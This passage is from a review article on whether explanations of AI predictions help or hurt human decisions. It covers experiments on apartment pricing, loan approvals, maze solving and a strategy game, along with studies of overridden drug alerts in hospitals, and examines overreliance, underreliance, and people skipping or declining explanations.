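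People who saw eight coefficients departed further from the model than the other three groups that had a model, in both Experiment 1 (p = 0.018) and Experiment 2 (p = 0.012). They also made larger errors (p = 0.007 and p < 0.001, respectively). They were the worst at guessing what the model would predict, although they had its complete formula on the screen. Using the formula meant multiplying eight pairs of numbers and adding the results, which few people can do in their heads.

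The same display was therefore associated with both errors. Its users departed from the model where it was useful and, like users of the two-coefficient display, trusted it too much where it was badly wrong. Averaging their departures over all twelve apartments could have hidden this, because the two effects run in opposite directions.

Neither effect on the ordinary apartments was large. The biggest gap in error between any two groups with a model was about 1% of the average price ($16,000) in Experiment 1 and about 3% in Experiment 2. Whether people had a model mattered far more than how much of it they could see.

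### Was it overload?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. They say that by information overload they mean visual overload, in which the items on a display compete for attention, and not load on working memory. They measured neither kind. They had no eye tracking, load ratings or records of how participants reasoned, so they inferred overload from participants' answers.

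Those answers fit the idea only in part. On the three-bathroom apartment, people with two coefficients stayed closest to the wrong price in both experiments, although eight coefficients should have done more harm if more numbers distract people more. In Experiment 2, the average estimate was $146,000 for people with two coefficients and $136,000 for people with eight. The number of features made no significant difference in Experiment 1 (p = 0.29) and a barely significant one in Experiment 2 (p = 0.045), so this evidence is too weak to conclude that two coefficients are worse than eight. It also doesn't show that the harm grows with the amount of information.

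The fullest display does stand out in the result for the ordinary apartments, but the researchers looked for this result only after seeing the outcome of Experiment 4. Their planned comparison, between two visible coefficients and the eight-feature black box, found no difference in how closely people followed the model (p = 0.5 in Experiment 1 and p = 0.63 in Experiment 2). The averages for Experiment 1 also suggest that whether people saw the coefficients mattered more than how many there were. Showing the coefficients increased people's departure from the model by $11,000 when there were two and by $13,000 when there were eight.

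The content of the longer display may have been a problem too. The eight-feature model had a negative coefficient for total rooms, which corrected for the overlap between rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants could easily have taken it to mean that, according to the model, extra rooms made an apartment cheaper, and trusted the model less as a result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues raise this possibility. A shorter panel with the same puzzling number might have had the same effect.

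### Anchoring, and what happened when people estimated first

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have already seen or given. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their own guess of the model's prediction when they gave their final estimate. People who saw two coefficients could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million. People with a black box guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would account for the strange layout. Both groups may then have kept their final estimates close to their guesses, which would produce the observed difference even if nobody was overloaded.

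The researchers changed the procedure in Experiment 3 so that they could calculate the weight of advice, which requires a first estimate. A thousand new participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard anything about a model, then saw its predictions and revised their answers. This time, seeing the model's coefficients made no significant difference to how well people corrected it on the two-bathroom apartment (p = 0.34) or the three-bathroom one (p = 0.85).

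The finding about ordinary apartments did not reappear either, and the averages point the other way. People's final estimates differed from the model's by an average of $123,000 with two visible coefficients and $125,000 with eight, compared with $142,000 and $131,000 for black-box models. The paper's appendix gives p = 0.04 for the overall effect of visibility. Among people who had estimated first, those who saw the coefficients agreed slightly more with the model where it was useful and showed no additional overreliance where it was wrong.

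Estimating first may have made people look more closely at each apartment, as the researchers suppose. But unlike in the other experiments, participants in Experiment 3 also practised on three apartments rather than ten, never saw the model during practice and did not have to guess its predictions. Any of these changes could have contributed.

### The warning about unusual apartments

The fourth experiment tested the overload account more directly. Its 800 participants no longer guessed the model's predictions, which removed that source of anchoring. All of them used the two-feature model, and half could see its coefficients. They were shown the three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet and an even stranger one, priced by the model at $1.1 million, that had the same rooms in 350 square feet. For these two apartments, half of each group saw a warning in red. According to a preprint of the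 paper, it read, "This apartment has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms," and a second line asked people to take this into account.

| Apartment and condition | Coefficients visible | Black box | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no warning | $1.43m | $1.32m | < 0.001 |
| 726 square feet, warning | $1.27m | $1.27m | 0.996 |
| 350 square feet, no warning | $1.03m | $0.92m | < 0.001 |
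| 350 square feet, warning | $0.89m | $0.84m | 0.10 |

Seeing the coefficients again made people correct the model less when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take this as support for overload, because the warning pointed out the detail that the coefficients had caused people to miss.

A significant difference in one condition and a nonsignificant one in another do not prove that the conditions differ. Showing that the warning changed the effect of the coefficients requires an interaction test, which compares the two differences with each other. The paper reports no such test for Experiment 4, but its published figures allow a rough one.

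For the larger apartment, the coefficients raised estimates by $110,000 without the warning and by nothing with it. The paper gives a t-value of 3.65 for the first difference, so its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is $110,000 ÷ 3.65, or about $30,000. If the second difference has a similar standard error, the standard error of the gap between them is √(30,000² + 30,000²), or about $42,000. The gap of $110,000 is 2.6 times that, above the usual threshold of 1.96. For the smaller apartment, the coefficients raised estimates by $110,000 without the warning and $50,000 with it. That gap is $60,000, only 1.4 times its standard error. The warning therefore probably reduced the harm for the larger apartment, but the data are too imprecise to show whether it did for the smaller one.

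Even a clear interaction would leave the cause open. The warning told people that something was wrong, so it would have helped them whatever had misled them. They might have believed the inflated price because the screen showed a reason for it, namely three bathrooms at $350,000 each. Or they might have learned to price apartments the way the model did. In a small trial run for Experiment 3, people who had been using the two-coefficient display were shown new apartments, and even before they had seen the model's predictions, their estimates were close to them (p < 0.001). Someone who has learned to add $350,000 per bathroom will overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, even if they have attention to spare. This would also explain why the shorter formula, which is easier to learn, did at least as much harm as the longer one.

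A designer can use the warning without knowing which of these explanations is correct. People who had both the coefficients and the warning gave lower estimates than people who had neither, $1.27 million against $1.32 million for the larger apartment and $0.89 million against $0.92 million for the smaller. On these averages, adding a warning worked at least as well as hiding the explanation, but it didn't eliminate the error. The model would have valued a 726-square-foot apartment with one bathroom at $816,000, so people who had just read that the layout was unusual still put a high value on the other two bathrooms.

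The warning also relied on the researchers already knowing which apartments were odd, which they would not know in practice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to detect such cases. At the loan officer's bank, it might flag an applicant of 34 who claims thirty years with the same employer. The feature weights would show a large and sensible-looking reduction in risk for steady employment, even though the number itself is impossible. But a detector like this would also flag some ordinary applicants, and the experiment included no false alarms, so it provides no evidence of how soon people would start ignoring the detector.

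### A strategy game with two kinds of explanation

An earlier experiment recorded how long people spent on their explanations, a more direct measure of the burden. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 students with no background in computer science or AI tried to understand a program that played a simple strategy game. The program had learned to play by trial and error over 30,000 games. At each of 14 decision points, it had to attack one of four quadrants of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damaging friends or being damaged itself.

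The program estimated the future points from each possible attack and chose the attack with the highest total. Each total was the sum of six parts, such as the points for destroying an enemy fort or the penalty for damaging a town. One kind of explanation showed the parts as bars, so people could see the gains and losses the program predicted for each attack. With four attacks and six parts, that could mean 24 bars for a single decision.

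The other kind was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affected the output. To make them, the researchers changed one property of an object in the input, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the program's estimate changed. Brighter colours marked larger changes. The five types of map covered health, size and other properties.

One group of students saw the bars, another saw the maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the program's moves. At every decision point, students predicted which object the program would attack before seeing its choice and the explanation, so their predictions depended on what they had learned from earlier explanations. At the end, they described how the program made its decisions.

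Students who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). On its own, this result would favour showing people more. The bars also helped some students find a fault in the program, which had learned to predict heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked enemies. Only eight students noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars.

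However, students who saw both explanations made the worst predictions of the four groups at three of the 14 decision points, where the control group made the best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to too much information. One student with both explanations called it "confusing all around to figure out the main factor". At one of the three points, another such student considered the program's health, then friends and enemies, then the targets' health, and chose wrongly. A student in the control group picked the enemy with the least health and was right.

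These three points are weak evidence. Anderson and colleagues report no significance test for them and singled them out after seeing the results. If four groups have equal ability, one particular group will come first and another particular group last at one point in twelve by chance. The chance of that happening at three or more of 14 points is about 10%, assuming the points are independent, which is not quite true. The control group may also have been lucky, because a simple rule does well whenever the program happens to follow it. At two other points, where the program attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, all four groups did worse than guessing.

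The timing results are more consistent. Anderson and colleagues added the extra time students took with only the bars, and the extra time they took with only the maps, to the control group's average. Students with both explanations took longer than this total at all 14 decision points. They apparently spent the additional time trying to fit the two explanations together, which students with only one did not have to do. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, although they had eight minutes for most decisions and twelve for the first. A loan officer with thirty applications to review has far less time for each. If her bank tests feature weights and a written reason separately, it may underestimate how long she will need when she has both.

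The game tested how well students understood the program by asking them to predict what it would do. It never offered them advice to accept or reject, so it cannot show whether this burden leads to overreliance or underreliance. Being able to describe a program well also does not guarantee good predictions of its behaviour. Students wrote their descriptions once, after the last decision, but for each prediction they had to apply what they knew to a new map under time pressure. Using AI advice is closer to making those predictions than to writing a description.

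### Later studies

There appears to be no direct replication of the apartment experiments from 2025 or 2026. Three studies from 2025 bear on parts of them.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) compared several levels of explanation for AI advice on breast cancer, from none to increasingly detailed, and measured mental demand and stress. The most complex and detailed explanations raised mental demand, while concise and visually clear ones showed the most promise for reducing it. This supports the assumption that detail can be a burden, at least in this medical task, but higher mental demand is not by itself evidence of overload.

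*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) is closer to the apartment experiments, because it compared a model whose workings people could see with a black box. Participants forecast bicycle demand, and their average error was 108.75 with the visible model and 115.90 with the black box. The difference favours the visible model but could be due to chance (p = 0.09). There was no sign of general harm, but the harm in the apartment experiments was concentrated in one or two strange cases, and similar harm here could easily be missed in an average over many forecasts.

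In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), transparent AI helped participants mark arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, in recordings from sleeping patients. Their F1 score, which combines the share of real events they found with the share of their marks that were correct, was 18% higher on average with transparent AI than with black-box AI. The advantage rose to about 30% when they used the AI for quality control. Transparency made no significant difference to the accuracy of their total arousal counts, but participants rated the transparent version as more useful and its output as easier to validate.

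That last rating may explain some of the contrast with the apartment experiment. Someone marking a sleep recording can check the AI's suggestion against the recording. The coefficients showed the apartment buyers how the model had arrived at $1.5 million, but gave them no way to find out what anyone would actually pay.

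## Evidence that people skip explanations or ignore predictions

The apartment experiments could not show whether anyone had read the coefficients, so they could not distinguish people the display had misled from people who had given up on it. Other researchers have measured disregard more directly by timing how long people looked at an explanation, asking them what they had used, or letting them choose whether to see it. They found that disregard is common, but few of them measured cognitive load, so their results are much weaker evidence that overload causes it.

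### How long people looked

Spillner and colleagues set out to compare ways of presenting explanations. They examined whether people skipped the explanations only after most participants missed an instruction hidden in one of them, so this analysis is exploratory. It covers 283 people recruited online, who each judged 15 Portuguese students from a table of grades, credits, family background and debts, before and after seeing the AI's suggestion, which was right for 11 of the 15. One group of 72 saw only the suggestion. The others also saw how much each fact had counted towards it, as coloured highlighting in the table (74 people), a bar chart (63) or a written text (74).

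The researchers timed the final decision, so nobody could have spent longer than that reading the explanation. Half of these decisions took less than 5.9 seconds, but that figure includes people who had no explanation to read. The 44.8% of cases that took under five seconds may include them too. Five seconds is enough to read about 20 words or look quickly at a chart.

Compared with people who had no explanation, participants took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4 times as long with text. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed.

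Both results affect how to interpret people's failure to notice the hidden instruction. The researchers added it in a second round of the study, which tested the bar chart and the text, so the 87% who missed it belonged to the groups that spent longest on their explanations. The AI also agreed with them in that case, so this is good evidence that people don't read an explanation word for word when they have no reason to doubt the answer, but much weaker evidence that they skip explanations altogether.

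Quick decisions did no obvious harm. Final answers given in under two seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than twenty seconds. The slow decisions were probably harder, so this doesn't mean that reading made people less accurate. Participants seem to have spent their time where they had doubts, which is a reasonable way to save effort but makes them unlikely to notice a mistake they share with the AI.

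When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time, including 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. They kept a wrong answer in just over half of the cases where the AI could have corrected them. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, relative AI reliance (RAIR) was 48% and relative self-reliance (RSR), the rate at which participants kept a right answer when the AI was wrong, was 66%.

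Some participants may have ignored the suggestion, and others may have considered it and preferred their own judgement. The longer participants had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to give it up. This favours the second possibility, because it looks more like attachment to a decision than exhaustion. Spillner and colleagues did not measure cognitive load, so they could not test this directly.

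People followed the AI most when they had the text explanations, which were the longest. This suggests that overload was not the main reason for disregard. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, users of the eight-coefficient display departed furthest from the model. Spillner and colleagues describe people with text explanations as 6.5 times as likely to switch, but 6.5 is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. In their statistical model, someone with no explanation and no experience of AI has about a 36% chance of switching. Multiplying the odds by 6.5 raises that chance to about 79%, which is roughly twice as likely. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from 2.0 to 21.7.

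Some of the difference in switching between formats could also be due to a change in the AI. The researchers tested highlighting in the first round, with AI suggestions they had scripted, and tested the bar chart and the text in the second, with a trained model.

The extra persuasion also didn't help people choose when to follow the advice. Among participants with no experience of AI, those with the text switched in 76.7% of disagreements when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Participants who had used AI before switched less often with the text, in 51.1% of disagreements when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. Getting inexperienced users to spend more time on an explanation mostly replaced underreliance with overreliance.

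### What people said they had used

For each loan request, Cau and Spano asked the 192 participants who had explanations to rank three parts of the screen by their importance to the decision: the applicant's details, the explanation, and the information about the AI (its prediction, confidence and test accuracy). Participants ranked the applicant's details first, the explanation second and the AI information last. Taken at face value, these rankings suggest that participants were more inclined to disregard the prediction than the explanation.

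That ranking is hard to reconcile with Cau and Spano's results when they separated the requests by the AI's confidence. The AI information ranked above the explanation when confidence was high, and the two tied when it was low. Since half the requests were of each kind, the explanation should not rank above the AI information overall.

What people did also fits poorly with their putting the AI information last. These averages come from the paper's results for each of the eight requests:

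| AI's prediction | Number of requests | Participants who followed it | Difficulty rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 2 | 88% | 3.2 |
| Right, low confidence | 3 | 57% | 3.8 |
| Wrong, high confidence | 2 | 79% | 3.4 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 1 | 72% | 3.5 |

Participants followed 84% of the high-confidence predictions and 61% of the low-confidence ones. The requests differed in other ways too, but Cau and Spano found a statistically significant effect of confidence. A number can influence people even if they don't consider it important, and a ranking of this kind records only what they believe influenced them.

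The table also shows a good deal of underreliance. Participants rejected 43% of the correct predictions that came with low confidence. They used the confidence shown on the screen, which was between 9% and 43%, and reasonably discounted the AI's answers. This information misled them because the low-confidence predictions in this set were right three times out of four, and the high-confidence ones only half the time.

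The difficulty ratings give little support to the idea that explanations overloaded users. Explanation type affected the ratings only when the AI was right, when counterfactuals lowered them by an extra 0.48 points (p = 0.0009). Similar past cases put about as many values on the screen in almost the same layout, but had no measurable effect on difficulty, reliance or accuracy. The amount of information therefore cannot explain the difference between the two.

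Accuracy also differed little between the types of explanation. Cau and Spano had predicted that feature weights would do best. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they required p to be below 0.01. Feature weights (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals (p = 0.015) showed some improvement but missed that threshold, and rules and similar cases showed none. Accuracy did not differ significantly in direct comparisons between the conditions.

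A later, exploratory analysis was more favourable to counterfactuals. They helped mainly on requests that the AI got wrong and made almost no difference on those it got right. If that pattern held up, it would mean that counterfactuals helped people spot bad advice. But the researchers looked at many combinations of explanation, confidence and correctness, so one of them was likely to look good by chance.

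Cau and Spano also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They expected low scorers to skip the explanation and rank the AI information second. Low and high scorers gave the same ranking, and they did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.78) or rated difficulty (p = 0.47). If the effort of reading were the main obstacle, low scorers should have valued explanations less. This is only indirect evidence, because participants did not have to show that they had read anything.

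### Declining an explanation before seeing it

An explanation can't overload people who don't try to process it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) let people decline an explanation before seeing it. The experiments first appeared in a Harvard Business School working paper in December 2025.

Participants in the main experiment acted as loan officers for a private American lender, and some of their decisions determined what happened to real $10,000 loans. Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one classed by an AI as low risk and the other as high risk. Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), describes the choice as approving only the low-risk borrower or overriding the AI and approving both. The plan called for 2,500 participants.

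*Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the working paper, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. The gap is large, although the two percentages do not describe exactly the same people, because the planned design offered the choice about scores to a smaller group.

Chan attributes part of this to some people preferring not to know. Half the participants were offered a fixed bonus, and half one that depended on repayment. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, another summary of the paper, gives the amounts as $0.50 and $1.00. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction, which could help them earn the bonus. They were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, and about 10 points more likely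 in a condition that drew attention to auditing the AI for fairness.

The explanation could reveal that the AI had rated a borrower as riskier partly because of their race and gender. Participants who learned this became 7.4 points more likely to favour equal treatment of the two borrowers. Someone who wanted the bonus could avoid weighing it against equal treatment by following the AI without opening the explanation.

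The amount of information is unlikely to explain this avoidance. For some participants, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with a meaningless detail, whether their phone numbers were odd or even, and the difference between the two bonus groups almost disappeared. It also shrank when Chan described the explanation as purely financial. The people whose pay depended on repayment had no special dislike of reading, but they avoided an explanation when it might reveal something awkward about a profitable choice.

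That motive explains only part of the disregard. The increase was 8.8 points, which Altiorem also gives as 19.5%, implying that around 45% of the people on a fixed bonus declined the explanation in the same comparison. This larger group had no repayment bonus to protect. Perhaps they expected the explanation to be tedious, or just wanted to finish. Chan's registered outcomes include no measure of cognitive load, so the expected effort of reading remains a possible reason.

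### Misjudging what an explanation is worth

In Chan's second experiment, which did not involve fairness, participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan and stated how much they would pay for an explanation of the AI's assessment. In the Harvard summary's example, the AI had labelled a borrower "high risk", possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. An explanation would show whether the gap was the reason.

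Participants then received some private information for free. The borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate, which is a much better sign than having been fired. This should have made the explanation more valuable:

1. If the gap caused the "high risk" label, the participant now knows that the AI misread it and can largely discount the label.
2. If something else caused the label, the certificate is no reason to discount it.
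3. Only the explanation can show which of these is true.

Yet the amount that participants would pay fell by 25.6% after they received the private information. Chan concludes that people failed to think through how they would use the explanation in each case. When participants in another part of the experiment were guided through the reasoning, the amount they would pay rose by 23.7%. The explanation was no shorter or simpler, so a lighter load would not account for the rise. The guidance may have made some participants feel they were expected to value the explanation more, although they had a reason to take the price they stated seriously.

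The loan officer who remembers that the bank's payment system failed is in the same position. Her panel is more useful to her than to a colleague who doesn't know about the failure, because she can use it to check whether the missed payment affected the score. But knowing about the failure may make her feel that she already understands the case. She would then skip the panel because she underestimated its benefit, which the cost-benefit account treats separately from the effort of reading it. A shorter panel would therefore help her little. A question beside the weight about whether the bank has any reason to doubt the payment record might help more, though Chan did not test this.

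These findings come from online participants who were paid small sums to play loan officers. Real loan officers have legal duties and reputations to protect, which could make them more willing to check for discrimination or more eager to avoid finding it.

### Overridden alerts in hospitals

The best-documented case of people disregarding predictions at work is the drug alert. When a doctor orders a medicine, prescribing software checks it against the patient's record and warns of possible harm, such as an interaction with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Many of these systems use fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the doctor faces much the same decision as the user of an AI prediction.

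Doctors override most alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. An override is underreliance only if the doctor should have followed the alert, and experts in the studies judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. For alerts about drug interactions alone, the range was 0% to 95%. Experts within a study usually agreed closely, so most of this variation probably reflects differences between the systems, the alerts and the standards for judging them.

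*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) shows how misleading an override rate can be. Between 2019 and 2021, software at the hospital it evaluated generated 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. If the reviewed cases were typical, pharmacists would have objected to about 28 of the 882 overrides in every 1,000 alerts. The software produced false alarms because it checked for interactions over too long a period and didn't account for relevant facts about individual patients.

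A doctor who overrides an alert may still have read it and intended to follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital, of which physicians overrode 92.2%. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. If those reasons are honest, about 60% of the overrides came from physicians who had read the warning and intended to act on it. But some may have picked whichever reason let them continue.

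Overriding alerts can still be dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) covers 24,849 interaction alerts in American primary care, from a system whose designers had tried to remove unimportant warnings. Clinicians still accepted only 40%. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 overrides included 34 that put patients at greater risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction, and 26 that raised the risk of heart damage.

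### Too many alerts, or too many bad ones

Hospital staff and researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, pointed out that the term is poorly defined and separated two mechanisms it could refer to. Cognitive overload depends on the amount and complexity of the work and on the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones. In desensitisation, a person responds less and less to an alert as it is repeated. A repeated alert is easy to process because its content is familiar, so someone could become desensitised to it without being overloaded.

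Alerts can be very repetitive. At the hospital in the 2022 evaluation, a single combination of two blood thinners produced 49.8% of the alerts. A prescriber who has dismissed the same warning many times without consequences has learned that it rarely matters, and may dismiss it again for a patient for whom it does.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a narrative review, describes a study by Slight and colleagues in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts in a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. The reviewers caution that the study compared different nurses at one point in time and relied partly on self-reports. Shifts with more than 20 alerts probably also have sicker patients, more interruptions and more false alarms, any of which could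 lead a nurse to dismiss an alert.

False alarms give people a good reason to stop responding. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and classed the effects as mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Several of the studies linked frequent, unspecific alerts to slower or weaker responses, and in some hospitals staff had disabled the alarms.

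Interviews point to timing as another cause. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians said they dismissed alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. They also mentioned time pressure and information overload. But some reported little fatigue because their alerts were so poor that they had stopped relying on them.

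All of these studies concern too many alerts, not too much explanation. A drug alert may be only a sentence or two long, and shortening it would not make it appear less often or make it more accurate. The loan officer also sees the score when she has to make a decision anyway, while an alert interrupts a doctor who has usually made one. In both settings, though, users learn from a system's record. If most of the bank's "decline" recommendations turned out to be unfounded, the officer would have reason to ignore the next one however well the panel explained it.

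| Study | What people ignored | Was load measured? | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillner and colleagues (2025) | Details of explanations; the AI's right answer in 52% of the disagreements where it was right | No | The AI already agreed with them; attachment to their first answer |
| Cau and Spano (2025) | 43% of right predictions made with low confidence | Yes, by difficulty ratings | The screen told them the AI was unsure |
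| Chan, main experiment (2025–26) | The explanation, which about 55% declined | No | Wish to avoid learning of bias; lack of interest; expected effort |
| Chan, second experiment (2025–26) | The added value of an explanation | No | Failure to see how it would combine with what they knew |
| *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) | 46% to 96% of drug alerts | No; the review compares override rates and appropriateness | Wrong or irrelevant alerts; advice followed in another way |
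| Slight and colleagues, as described in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) | More alerts among nurses who received over 20 a shift | Only the number of alerts and self-reported vigilance | Busier shifts; sicker patients; more false alarms |

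## Why people read some explanations and skip others

Users' tendency to skip explanations may help explain why adding them to predictions has often failed to improve decisions. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021), 300 people either judged whether an American had a high income or predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. A third of them worked alone, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an if-then rule that explained it. On the income task, predictions made people more accurate (p < 0.01), but adding the rules brought no significant further gain (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, neither the predictions nor the rules made a significant difference to accuracy.

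The rules did not noticeably slow people down either, so participants may have barely read them, or reading them may have saved as much time as it took. Only 14 of the 200 people who had an AI were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanation. The experiment had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), explanations seemed to make people accept more of the AI's predictions, right or wrong, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023). Alufaisan and colleagues cite two experiments that did find a benefit, one on fake hotel reviews and one on the fat content of meals, along with three that found none. A useful theory has to account for both kinds of result.

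### Weighing effort against payoff

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people choose how much effort to put into a decision. People can do the task alone, check the AI's prediction (with the help of the explanation, if there is one), or accept it unchecked. Each option takes some time and effort and has some expected benefit, such as a bonus, professional pride or an avoided mistake. People pick the option that seems to offer the most benefit for the time and effort, usually without consciously working it out. On this view, overreliance is a choice that should change when the effort or benefits change, whereas earlier accounts treated it as an almost unavoidable bias.

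The paper gives no formula for the choice, but here is one way it could work, using invented numbers. Suppose the loan officer would spend up to 30 minutes to turn a wrong decision into a right one. The value of each option, in minutes, is then 30 multiplied by its chance of producing the right decision, minus the time it takes.

| Option | Chance of a right decision | Minutes needed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
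| Accept the AI's prediction | 80% | 0 | 24.0 |
| Work from the application alone | 90% | 8 | 19.0 |
| Check with a short explanation | 90% | 2 | 25.0 |
| Check with a long explanation | 92% | 5 | 22.6 |

If the screen shows only the prediction, she accepts it, because working through the application would take eight minutes, more than the gain in accuracy is worth to her. Adding the short explanation makes checking the best option. If the bank then replaces it with the long one, checking becomes two percentage points more accurate, which is worth 0.6 minutes to her, but takes three minutes longer. She goes back to accepting predictions unchecked, and her accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, even though the long explanation is more informative.

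A short explanation can also fail if it barely improves her accuracy. If it took two minutes but raised her chance of being right only from 80% to 82%, checking would again be worth 22.6. If the application took only one minute to assess, working alone would be worth 26 and she would not need an explanation. The account therefore predicts that explanations reduce overreliance most when a task takes a lot of work and the explanation makes checking quick.

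### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions on 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so participants had no strong reason to defer to the AI. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 grids, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Participants solved 30 test mazes in the easy and medium conditions and 15 in the hard condition.

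The main explanation highlighted the AI's route from the start to its chosen exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could catch the mistake.

These are the main results. Positive numbers mean more overreliance in the condition named first.

| Comparison | Mazes | Difference | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only vs highlighted route | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
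| Prediction only vs highlighted route | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Prediction only vs highlighted route | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written route vs highlighted route | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written route vs highlighted route | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 1 cent vs 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| Prediction only vs highlighted route, with bonuses | Hard | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

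The differences are probably in log odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. They cannot be percentage points, because one interval elsewhere in the paper runs past 150. If they are log odds, 1.74 means that the odds of accepting a wrong prediction in a hard maze were nearly six times as high without the highlighted route as with it.

In the first experiment, highlighting clearly reduced overreliance only in hard mazes, as the account predicts. But the effects in hard and medium mazes differ by 0.82, with a standard error of roughly 0.77 estimated from the intervals, so the difference could easily be due to chance. So could the difference between hard and easy mazes. The researchers had also excluded any easy maze that someone in a pre-test got wrong, which left little overreliance in easy mazes for an explanation to reduce. The results are good evidence that highlighting helps in hard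 mazes, but weaker evidence that it helps more there than in easier ones.

The second experiment varied how hard the explanation was to use. Some participants saw the AI's route as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right") beside the maze, and they overrelied more than those who saw it highlighted. Both formats gave the same route, so the difference came from how hard the list was to use. People with the list did about as badly as people with no explanation. The researchers recruited the list group separately and compared them with participants from the first experiment, so differences between the two groups of recruits may have contributed to the result.

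A list of directions is also unusually unpersuasive. By contrast, the written explanations in Spillner and colleagues' study made people more likely to adopt the AI's answer, which would not be expected from the effort of checking alone.

In a third, exploratory experiment, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to 0%, which Vasconcelos and colleagues take as a sign that people rarely accept a prediction they know is wrong. Only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong predictions each, so the true rate could be several per cent. Software that could detect the crossing could also have rejected the route, and no comparable signal exists for loans.

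### What people would pay to save effort

In the fourth experiment, each of the 114 participants earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied less when the bonus was higher, but highlighting the route had a larger estimated effect than the fiftyfold increase in the bonus. An employer might therefore gain more from making predictions easier to check than from paying people to be careful, at least where that is possible.

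The fifth experiment used payments to measure the effort. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's prediction and earning fewer credits for solving one with an explanation as well. The smaller payment was adjusted after each choice to find the point at which people valued the two options equally. Someone indifferent between 100 credits without the explanation and 70 with it valued the explanation at 30 credits.

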